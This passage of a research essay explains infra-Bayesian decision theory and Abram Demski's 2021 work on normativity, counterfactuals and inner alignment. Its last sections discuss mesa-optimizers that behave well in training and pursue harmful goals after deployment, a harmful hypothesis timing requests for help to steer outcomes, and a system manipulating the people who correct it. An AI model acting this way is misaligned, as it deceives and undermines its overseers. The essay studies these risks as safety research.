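Kosoy addresses this problem by letting a hypothesis leave some questions open. Each hypothesis becomes a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" means the set includes its boundary. Credal sets come from the study of imprecise probabilities, which has a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*.

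In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every second bit is 0. The credal set for this hypothesis contains every distribution that makes those bits 0 for certain. The other bits can take any values, including a pattern that no computer could generate. Averaging over the set would leave a single distribution, which assigns a definite probability to every bit, including those the hypothesis leaves open.

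The agent has a prior over credal sets, just as a Bayesian has one over distributions. If hypothesis *i* has prior probability *pᵢ* and credal set *Cᵢ*, the value of a policy is

Σ *pᵢ* × (the lowest expected utility of the policy under any distribution in *Cᵢ*),

and the agent picks the policy with the highest value. Kosoy and Appel use the name "Murphy" for an imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution in each set. If the true environment lies in one of the sets, and the agent can learn which one, then in the long run it gets at least the utility that this set guarantees.

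Suppose an event has a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45, an interval that Kosoy used as an illustration. One bet costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the event happens. Another costs 0.60 and pays 1 if it does not.

| | Expected gain at 0.3 | Expected gain at 0.45 | Worst case | Expected gain for a Bayesian at 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.025 |
| Bet against the event | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.025 |

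An agent that uses the interval declines both bets, whereas a Bayesian who settles on the midpoint bets against the event. Together, the bets cost 1 and always pay 1, so the worst case for the pair is 0. This is better than the sum of the separate worst cases, −0.15, because Murphy has to choose one probability for both bets.

One commenter on the 2020 posts objected to choosing by the worst case, since in the worst case he would have a stroke within seconds, and he did not plan his life around this. Kosoy replied that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses, and under some of them the chance of a stroke has a low upper limit. The agent can learn that one of these holds and plan accordingly. Appel added that hopeless hypotheses cancel out when policies are compared. If the agent gives 5% to a hypothesis under which a meteor may kill it whatever it does, every policy gets the same worst-case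 score from that 5%, so the choice between policies depends on the other 95%. The meteor might justify only precautions that take very little effort, such as phoning one's parents.

This answers the objection to the extent that the prior contains suitable hypotheses. When the agent has nothing better than a wide interval, it will turn down bets that most people would consider good. Kosoy defends the rule because it gives the agent a guarantee that it would not have if it assumed the best case.

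### Updating and infradistributions

Credal sets cause trouble when the agent receives evidence. The obvious method is to update each distribution in the set separately, but this can lead the agent to abandon a plan that it was right to make. Appel and Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, show this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which:

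- In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The agent therefore plans to say "tails" every time.

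Now the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately, "heads" earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, and "tails" earns 0 and 1. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to keep to its plan. It has forgotten what it stood to gain if the coin had landed tails, which was worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads when weighted by the chance of tails. Adding these amounts back restores the original ranking:

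| After the coin lands heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

An infradistribution stores the information needed for this. In place of each probability distribution, it has a pair (*m*, *b*). The measure *m* is a distribution scaled by the probability it gave the evidence, so a distribution that gave the evidence a 1% chance counts for less than one that gave it 50%. The number *b* is the expected utility from the branches that did not happen. The agent maximizes the lowest value, across the pairs, of *b* plus the expected utility under *m*. One can also describe an infradistribution without pairs, as a rule that assigns a value to each possible payoff scheme and never values a mixture of two schemes below the same weighted average of their values. A credal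 set is the simplest kind of infradistribution.

The drawback of this repair is that the agent's updates now depend on its utility function and on what it would have done had the evidence been different, whereas Bayes' rule needs neither. Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in different mathematical terms, and that the new part was combining it with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards.

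### Predictors

An agent can't exactly model a predictor that has modelled it, so Kosoy regards problems with predictors as cases where realizability fails. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's hypothesis leaves the prediction open but adds that the agent receives infinite utility if the prediction is wrong. Because the predictor is reliable, the agent will never see a wrong prediction, and the added claim fits everything it observes.

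| | Murphy picks "one box" | Murphy picks "both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy never chooses a wrong prediction, because that would be the best outcome for the agent. The agent therefore acts as if the predictor will be right and takes one box.

Counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss puzzle that Garrabrant also considered, is harder for the standard theories. Suppose the coin is fair. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100, and on heads, it gives the agent $1,000,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,950 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Yet once the predictor asks for the money, an agent following either causal or evidential decision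 theory refuses, because the coin has already landed tails and paying can't earn the reward.

An infra-Bayesian agent still accounts for that branch through the number *b*, which is $500,000 if the predictor expected payment and 0 if it expected refusal. Any action that proves the predictor wrong is worth infinity. Paying is therefore worth $499,950 if the predictor expected payment and infinity if it expected refusal, while refusing is worth infinity if it expected payment and 0 if it expected refusal. The agent pays because the worst case is $499,950 for paying and 0 for refusing. Updateless decision theory also recommends paying, since it tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Kosoy claims that infra-Bayesianism gives this theory its first full mathematical definition, and that an agent that repeatedly faces such a problem can learn to behave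 this way.

Kosoy at first considered the infinite reward ad hoc. It became more natural when she and Appel allowed empty credal sets, which represent something a hypothesis rules out. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the infinite reward follows without a separate rule. Appel later wrote that the trick had stopped being a "weird hack that happens to work".

In the comments on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022), a reader suspected that the trick was just evidential decision theory in disguise, with no weight on wrong predictions. The reply was that the two agree on Newcomb's problem but differ on counterfactual mugging. Another critic complained that the modeller puts in the answer by hand, since one might as well cross out the cases with wrong predictions. Kosoy answered that the theory is about agents that must learn what situation they are in, and that ordinary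 reinforcement learners do not reliably reach the best payoff in repeated games of this kind. This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of learning, but it explains less well why one box is the right choice in a single game.

The method fails on the transparent version of Newcomb's problem when the predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. An agent that would take both boxes sees an empty one, so the prediction about the full one is never tested. Kosoy and Appel's results require pseudocausality, meaning that what happens cannot depend on what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero. The problem disappears if there is a small chance that the box is full regardless of the prediction, and the agent can produce a similar effect by adding noise to its actions. Kosoy told Filan that such fixes were "a little hacky". She has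 since leaned towards saying that no learning agent should be expected to succeed without pseudocausality, because an agent that sees something its hypothesis ruled out should drop the hypothesis.

### What 2021 added

Most of the work described so far dates from August 2020. Appel's "Inframeasures and Domain Theory" appeared on 28 March 2021 and connected the new objects to domain theory, which computer scientists use to describe a computation through better and better approximations. "The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs" followed on 6 April and set out four equivalent ways to describe what an agent believes about its environment. It used the translations between them to define which beliefs are causal, pseudocausal or neither.

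Kosoy was also exploring a link to logic. Intersecting two credal sets works like "and", and taking the smallest convex set that contains both works roughly like "or". She hoped that agents could state hypotheses in this logic and that it would be easier to compute with than classical logic, but she had no proof of that.

The most ambitious work of the year was "Infra-Bayesian Physicalism", which Kosoy and Appel published in late 2021. Earlier versions of the theory treated the agent as outside the world, exchanging actions and observations with it. For such an agent, a complete hypothesis needs both the laws of physics and bridge rules, which translate particles and fields into what the agent's camera will record. These rules are far more complicated than the laws.

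Kosoy gives the example of a robot with a towel over its camera. For an agent that describes the world through its pixels, the hypothesis that physics changes when every pixel goes black is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics, so the robot has to take it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it because that camera has no special role in nature. An agent of this kind also can't understand evolution as an explanation of its own existence, since its hypotheses only cover what it observes.

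A physicalist hypothesis describes the world without taking any agent's point of view. It is a joint belief about what every program would output and the state of the physical world. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the agent knows its own source code, searches the hypothetical universe for places where that code is running, and expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there.

For this the agent needs to know which computations a universe runs. Kosoy and Appel use the bridge transform, which takes a physicalist hypothesis and adds the facts about computations that the physical world reveals. Roughly, a universe runs a program to the extent that the universe's physical state would have been different if the program's output had been different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the two outputs. A lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is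 0 and with probability 0.2 if it is 1. These two distributions overlap by 0.3 (0.2 for "lit" and 0.1 for "dark"), so the transform gives a probability of at most 0.3 that the program is not running, and at least 0.7 that it is.

The example also shows why the theory needs imprecise beliefs. An agent that already knew the output could not ask how the lamp would vary with it.

### The monotonicity principle

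The bridge transform gives only a lower limit on which computations the universe runs. A closer look at the world might always reveal more, so the agent can never rule out that a program is running. Its preferences must therefore obey the monotonicity principle: if the outputs of all programs stay the same, running more computations can never make a universe worse by the agent's standards.

For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself can never make the outcome worse. If such an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one, it must rank a world where copies of it see both at least as high as one where it sees only one, and either of those at least as high as one where it sees neither. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and adding a separate world can never make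 things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are.

Most people think that some lives and worlds are worse than nothing. Kosoy called this clash with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote about a year after publication that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. The original post offers several. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, so the principle need not hold for them. The mathematics may be wrong somewhere, although the obvious change would spoil the way beliefs improve as the agent learns more detail. An agent can never be sure that death is the end, so a preference for death over torment might be a belief about what follows death. The last option is that people should accept the principle.

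In 2023 a mathematician who had spent more than three months studying the theory under Kosoy objected that such an agent would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream, since the ice cream has positive value and the torment can't have negative value. Kosoy's best reply was that a finite universe has limited room, so a hell takes up space where something good could have been. But then the hell is bad only because it wastes space, and nobody is protected if their suffering helps the agent build more of what it likes. The critic considered physicalism a failed framework for this reason, though he thought ordinary infra-Bayesianism handled problems with predictors well. Kosoy and Appel have since noted in their post that there seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle.

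### From long posts to regret bounds

Few people could check this work, since Kosoy had said, according to the same critic, that only three people in the world fully understood the 2020 sequence. He also found many definitions and conjectures but very few theorems showing that an infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage over earlier idealized agents. adamShimi (2021) had already tried to make the sequence accessible in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, and others later tried too.

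Kosoy and Appel now warn newcomers that their original notation is obsolete and direct them to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, several parts of which appeared in 2025. Gelb starts from ordinary reinforcement learning and uses plain credal sets for as long as possible. She also covers worlds that move between states, with a credal set governing each transition. An agent can then group many detailed states together, make no assumption about what happens within each group, and still have a guarantee about its performance in the detailed world. Her final part treats Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar cases as games that a learner plays repeatedly.

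Kosoy herself turned from physicalism to a simpler setting where she could prove how fast an agent learns. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and receives a reward. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave each arm an unknown credal set in place of an unknown distribution. In each round an adversary may choose any distribution in the set for the chosen arm. Let *V*\* be the highest expected reward that someone who knew all the sets could guarantee in one round. The learner's regret after *T* rounds is

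*T* × *V*\* − (its expected total reward).

For a large class of these problems, Kosoy found a learner whose regret grows in proportion to √*T*. Its average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and a hundred times as many rounds make it a tenth as large. Regret here is measured against a more modest standard than the best choice in hindsight, and that standard is the natural one for a worst-case guarantee.

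Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, moved from bandits to a more general theory. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) had introduced to measure how hard a decision problem is to learn. When the coefficient is small, a learner can ensure that it either loses little or gains information in every round. Appel and Kosoy's version allows hypotheses that are credal sets. It also lets hypotheses that almost match the learner's current guess count partially, whereas an earlier version used a sharp cutoff.

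These bounds limit how many rounds a learner needs but not how much computing it must do in each. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a case where the computing is manageable too. The arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and the average outcome of each arm obeys unknown linear equations. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, plays the arm with the best worst case in that region, and enlarges the region when the observed average falls outside it. It never has to identify possibilities that the adversary doesn't use. A simple version that plays each arm in long blocks has regret of about *T*^(2/3), and a refined one achieves about √*T* in polynomial time.

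Kosoy now works at the Technion in Haifa and, with Pathak, at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), so this research continued after MIRI ended its own agent foundations team. Kosoy and Pathak present their algorithm as a small step towards alignment. They also proved that several slight generalizations of their problem are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless P = NP. A bandit problem is also much simpler than the situations that motivated the theory, because the arm a learner picks in one round doesn't change what is available in the next.

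## Abram Demski's essays on feedback, counterfactuals and inner alignment

In 2021 Abram Demski wrote mainly about how a machine could learn from fallible people what it should do, how an agent should reason about actions it doesn't take, and how to be sure that a trained system hasn't acquired goals of its own. The essays contain many arguments and research plans but few theorems.

Much of the groundwork dates from 2020. When MIRI asked its researchers for highlights of that year, Demski chose "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions", "Radical Probabilism", "Learning Normativity: A Research Agenda" and "Dutch-Booking CDT: Revised Argument". He called the last "a large-ish decision theory result" and said the other three expressed a shift in perspective that he had not yet fully tied together.

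### Logical induction and radical probabilism

The shift began with logical induction. A logical inductor runs a market where programs bet on unproved mathematical statements, and a slow proof process settles the bets. The prices serve as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that one can set them so that no efficient trader makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

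These prices can change because a trader has thought for longer, even if nobody has observed anything new, but a textbook Bayesian changes its beliefs only by conditioning on something it has become certain of. Demski credited the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with an earlier version of the looser view, which Jeffrey called radical probabilism. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski explained that this view keeps the laws of probability for beliefs held at any one time but drops the rule that every change must be a Bayesian update.

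Suppose you glimpse a cloth by candlelight, and your probability that it is green rises from 50% to 90%. You may not be able to justify the 90% by naming a fact you are now certain of. You can still describe the change by treating the glimpse as "virtual evidence" that is nine times as likely if the cloth is green as if it isn't. Demski found this approach more intuitive than Jeffrey's own.

If almost any change of belief is allowed, rational changes need some other test. Demski used Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose it money whatever happens. A commenter pointed out that a bookmaker with enough computing power could learn a non-Bayesian's habits and exploit them. Demski answered with the standard from logical induction, under which a realistic agent may lose some money, but a bookmaker with limited computing power must not be able to exploit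 it without limit.

The essay on utility functions treats values in a similar way. Theorists usually assign a utility to each complete possible world and then calculate expectations. Demski thought an agent could start from its expectations instead. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button eventually. No finite history can show that nobody ever will, so no program could calculate this utility by watching events. The agent can still judge which plans make a press more likely, and revise that judgment.

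### Learning normativity

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski used "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people convey with the word "should". He thought norms came out of complex negotiations between people, so they need not maximize any set of values. Norms also differ from what people actually do. English speakers correct one another's grammatical mistakes, for example, but a perfect imitator would reproduce them. Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with two colleagues in a process modelled on academic peer review, likewise distinguished normativity from the targets of value learning and imitation learning.

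In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), Demski started from the problem that we don't have a perfect loss function (the formula that scores a system during training). A powerful optimizer will exploit any error in the formula. The usual response is to make the system uncertain about its values and let it learn them, but someone still has to specify how it learns, and that specification can be wrong too.

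Demski therefore wanted a system to accept correction about how it learns as well as what it does. For example, a system might learn to write long answers because a reviewer tends to approve them. If the reviewer then explains that some of the approvals were careless, the system should change how it interprets the old ratings. If it now ignores nearly all of them, the reviewer should be able to object to that too. Every level of feedback can itself be corrected, so there are infinitely many levels. Nobody can give separate feedback on each one, so the system has to apply what it learns at one level to the others.

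A system free to reinterpret all feedback may reinterpret a correction that people meant literally. Demski's partial answer to this problem was to model the person as a logical inductor, whose judgements may be terrible at first but whose worst mistakes get corrected in time. He thought this fitted people better than a fixed set of preferences, because some changes in what people want are irrational and others come from legitimate reflection. But he did not expect the approach to solve manipulation, and said it would mostly have to assume that nothing had corrupted the feedback, which excludes one of the most worrying cases, a system that learns to influence the people correcting it.

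Demski tried to meet his requirements with an algorithm he called a recursive quantilizer, but he did not prove that it would learn the right norms. He has continued this work in a series of posts, *Pointing at Normativity*. "Teleosemantics!" (2023) discusses a theory that a belief or word gets its meaning from what some process selected it to match. "Complete Feedback" (2024) returns to the market used in logical induction and proposes that a trainer should be able to add any trader to it. The trainer could then correct any of the system's beliefs, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the system receives only rewards and observations. "Judgements" (2025) develops the same idea.

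### The Dutch book against causal decision theory

To choose well, an agent has to estimate what would happen if it took each action, including those it will not take. Demski used "causal decision theory" broadly, for any theory that makes these estimates with counterfactuals, whether or not the counterfactuals follow physical causes. Evidential decision theory uses conditional expectations, which are what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken the action. He argued that an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ can be led into a guaranteed loss. He later found his first version of the argument, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, fuzzy, and published a more rigorous one in 2020.

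Take Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and smaller sums: $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Suppose the agent thinks it is 50% likely to take one box. The conditional expectation for one-boxing is $10, because the predictor will have foreseen it. The causal estimate is only $5, because the money is already there or not, and the agent gives each possibility 50%. A bookmaker can then proceed as follows:

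1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a bet for $2. If the agent takes one box, the bet pays whatever was in the box minus $5. If the agent takes both, it pays nothing. The agent expects $5 with probability 0.5, so it values the bet at $2.50 and buys it.
2. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $1. The agent now reasons causally. If it takes one box, it expects the bet to pay $5 − $5 = $0. If it takes both, the bet is worthless. It is $1 better off selling in either case.
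3. The agent has paid $2 and received $1, so it has lost $1 whichever choice it makes.

For any action *a*, let cdt(*a*) be the counterfactual expectation and edt(*a*) the conditional expectation. A suitable bet is worth *P*(*a*) × |cdt(*a*) − edt(*a*)| to the agent beforehand and nothing when it chooses. The bookmaker needs to know only these three quantities, which the agent also knows. But the argument assumes that *P*(*a*) is above zero, and that accepting the bet changes neither the agent's choice nor anything else in the situation. It also assumes that the agent uses conditional expectations when it bets in advance and counterfactual ones when it acts.

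Defenders of causal decision theory can reject the assumption about *P*(*a*). The theory recommends taking both boxes, so an agent that follows it and knows this gives one-boxing a probability of zero, which makes the bet worthless from the start. MIRI highlighted in its newsletter a critique by Alex Mennen, who also considered an agent that sometimes acts at random to explore. Such an agent may buy the bet, but it sells it back only as part of its preferred choice, two-boxing, when the bet pays nothing anyway. The bet gets its value from the rare cases where the agent one-boxes at random, and the agent may still hold the bet in those cases, so the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit.

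Demski accepted that his argument covers only actions with positive probability. He replied that a decision theory should give good advice to any agent, including one that is unsure what it will do or that explores at random. In Mennen's example, the agent avoids the Dutch book, but the theory still recommends accepting it. The argument therefore no longer shows that every follower of the theory loses money, but it is still an objection to the theory as a standard for choice. Philosophers commonly judge decision theories by their advice to agents who don't follow them.

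Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, reached a related conclusion in a philosophy journal with a simpler case. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Since she predicted he would take at most one box, the buyer must think at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of containing $3. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so a buyer who follows causal decision theory buys a box. Yet the box he buys contains $3 only 25% of the time, so he loses $0.25 on average. If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for $0.20, he pays, although he could have kept his money by not buying a box.

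Some cases of this kind favour causal decision theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a series of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse, and argues that almost any two theories can each beat the other in some situations. This is a good reply to people who judge the theories by average winnings, but it has little bearing on Demski's argument, because he was objecting to an agent that buys a bet and then sells it back at a loss.

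### Troll Bridge

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski held that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in real situations. He did not conclude that agents should use evidential decision theory, however, because he thought an agent should not calculate one expectation from the other. He based this on Troll Bridge, a puzzle that his colleague Sam Eisenstat had presented as an argument for counterfactuals.

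An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a contradiction in its own logic, and the agent then gets −10. An evidential agent that reasons by proof never crosses:

1. It supposes that it can prove "if I cross, I get −10".
2. With such a proof it would refuse to cross, so if it crossed anyway, its logic would have to be faulty.
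3. The troll would then blow up the bridge, so crossing would indeed lead to −10.
4. The agent has now shown that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, an established result in logic, it can therefore prove the statement itself, and it stays put.

This is absurd, because the agent could cross and get 10. Demski's solution breaks the argument at step 2 by giving the agent a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing that a hypothetical proof can't change. Even under the supposition in step 1, the agent would then cross for a good reason, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The proof of disaster fails, so the agent's conditional expectation can also be 10. The two expectations differ only inside the hypothetical and agree in reality, so the bookmaker can't exploit the difference.

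Demski still had to explain how an agent would learn such expectations. Suppose the agent takes one box in the small version of Newcomb's problem and gets $10. If it believes that only physical causes matter, it concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. It can't learn that this is wrong unless it tries taking both. Conditional bets would avoid the problem, because a bet on what two-boxing pays is refunded when the agent takes one box, so a trader who correctly expected $1 loses nothing. But in ordinary logical induction, such bets respond to proofs in the way that causes trouble at the bridge. Demski wanted conditional bets without this flaw, but admitted that he had not constructed any.

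Demski had described the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled", subject to some mathematics, but that mathematics was the hard part, and his proposal did not cover counterfactual mugging or the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Kosoy asked whether there was a simple case where an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it did not respect logic in Demski's sense, and he knew of none. He thought her agents might well handle Troll Bridge by discarding hypotheses that did badly, but that this would not show what correct reasoning about the problem looks like. His case for a separate theory was therefore mainly about understanding, though he argued that it might also help with human values that no computable utility function can express.

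He also wanted to know which of these theories an agent would keep if it could rewrite itself. He suspected that a theory permitting two-boxing would do badly on this test, since an agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem would want to change its own code.

### A formal approach to inner alignment

Training a system amounts to searching an enormous space of possible programs for one that scores well. Some of these programs themselves search for ways to reach a goal, and researchers call them mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer with a harmful goal could score well throughout training and act on that goal only after deployment. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, posted on 12 May 2021, Demski wrote that nobody had a strong argument for ruling this out, which he considered the core of the problem.

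Demski thought a formal treatment was needed because colleagues kept trying to refute particular stories about how a mesa-optimizer might arise. One colleague supposed that the danger applied to systems trained to pursue rewards but not to systems trained only to predict, such as GPT. Refuting one story does not show that a system is safe, since the same outcome may arise another way. Demski wanted to define the dangerous behaviour precisely enough to prove that it was very unlikely. He began with idealized learners that compare programs by their length or by the computation they need.

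A preference for short programs may not make a learner safe, because harmful programs may not always be longer than harmless ones. A harmful program needs goals and plans as well as a model of the world, but a program that predicts a world full of people already has to model goals and planning. It may need few additional instructions to use them itself.

Limiting computation does not clearly help either. The least intelligent program is a table that lists the right answer for every possible input, but with 30 yes-or-no inputs the table needs more than a billion entries. A learner that prefers small circuits will therefore favor a clever algorithm over the table whenever one exists. Demski also considered measures that combine length and running time, including one that treats doubling the running time as equal to adding one bit to the program. A harmful program could get around a strict time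 limit by spreading its calculations over months of service. He did not prove that such approaches must fail, and thought there was too little evidence to say whether penalizing running time would help or hurt.

Earlier in 2021, Michael Cohen had proposed another approach, which was backed by a proof. His learner imitates a person and keeps a set of leading hypotheses, say 100. It acts only when they all agree, and otherwise asks the person what to do. If one of the 100 is harmless and always right, the others can't make the system take any action the harmless one disagrees with. Demski doubted that any hypothesis about a complicated world would always be right, and pointed out that comparing 100 neural networks takes about 100 times the computation of running one. His most serious objection was that a harmful hypothesis could still control when the system asked for help by disagreeing with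 the others. It might trigger a request at the worst possible moment, or use the requests to influence the outside world.

Cohen replied that a hypothesis that deliberately gives a wrong answer is exposed and discarded, so it gets only one chance. He did not believe that even a billion well-timed requests could cause human extinction. He also thought it would be real progress if harmful hypotheses could take control only by outnumbering the others and acting together. Cohen seems right about an imitator whose human supervisor can always step in. But Demski also argued that repeated runs of the same training method might all produce the same harmful program, and then their agreement would mean little.

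Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned the emphasis on formal work. He argued that if researchers know so little about mesa-optimizers, they should first understand them informally, just as nobody would use formal methods to write a country's constitution. He also said that being unable to rule out the danger was no reason to make it a priority without some positive reason to expect it. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case on this point, but he still found it worrying that harmful programs exist in the search space and would score well. He also remained optimistic that some formal problems were worth working on.

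John Wentworth objected that many of Demski's cases belong to outer alignment, the problem of specifying the right objective. For example, a system might have to predict a villain who is trying to manipulate it through its predictions. An accurate prediction gives the villain influence, and it isn't clear what anyone would want the system to do instead. Demski answered that a problem can be both inner and outer. Either way, he thought the usual statistical guarantees were inadequate, because they limit average error and a harmful program may need only one well-chosen mistake.

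Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, added that a proof about idealized learners might not apply to neural networks, which have different biases. Demski replied that if the idealized method were safe and neural networks were not, he would argue for building closer approximations of the idealized method, though he admitted this would mean giving up a lot. He had meant the prospectus as an outline for a longer document with precise definitions and a survey of every known approach, but he does not appear to have published that document.
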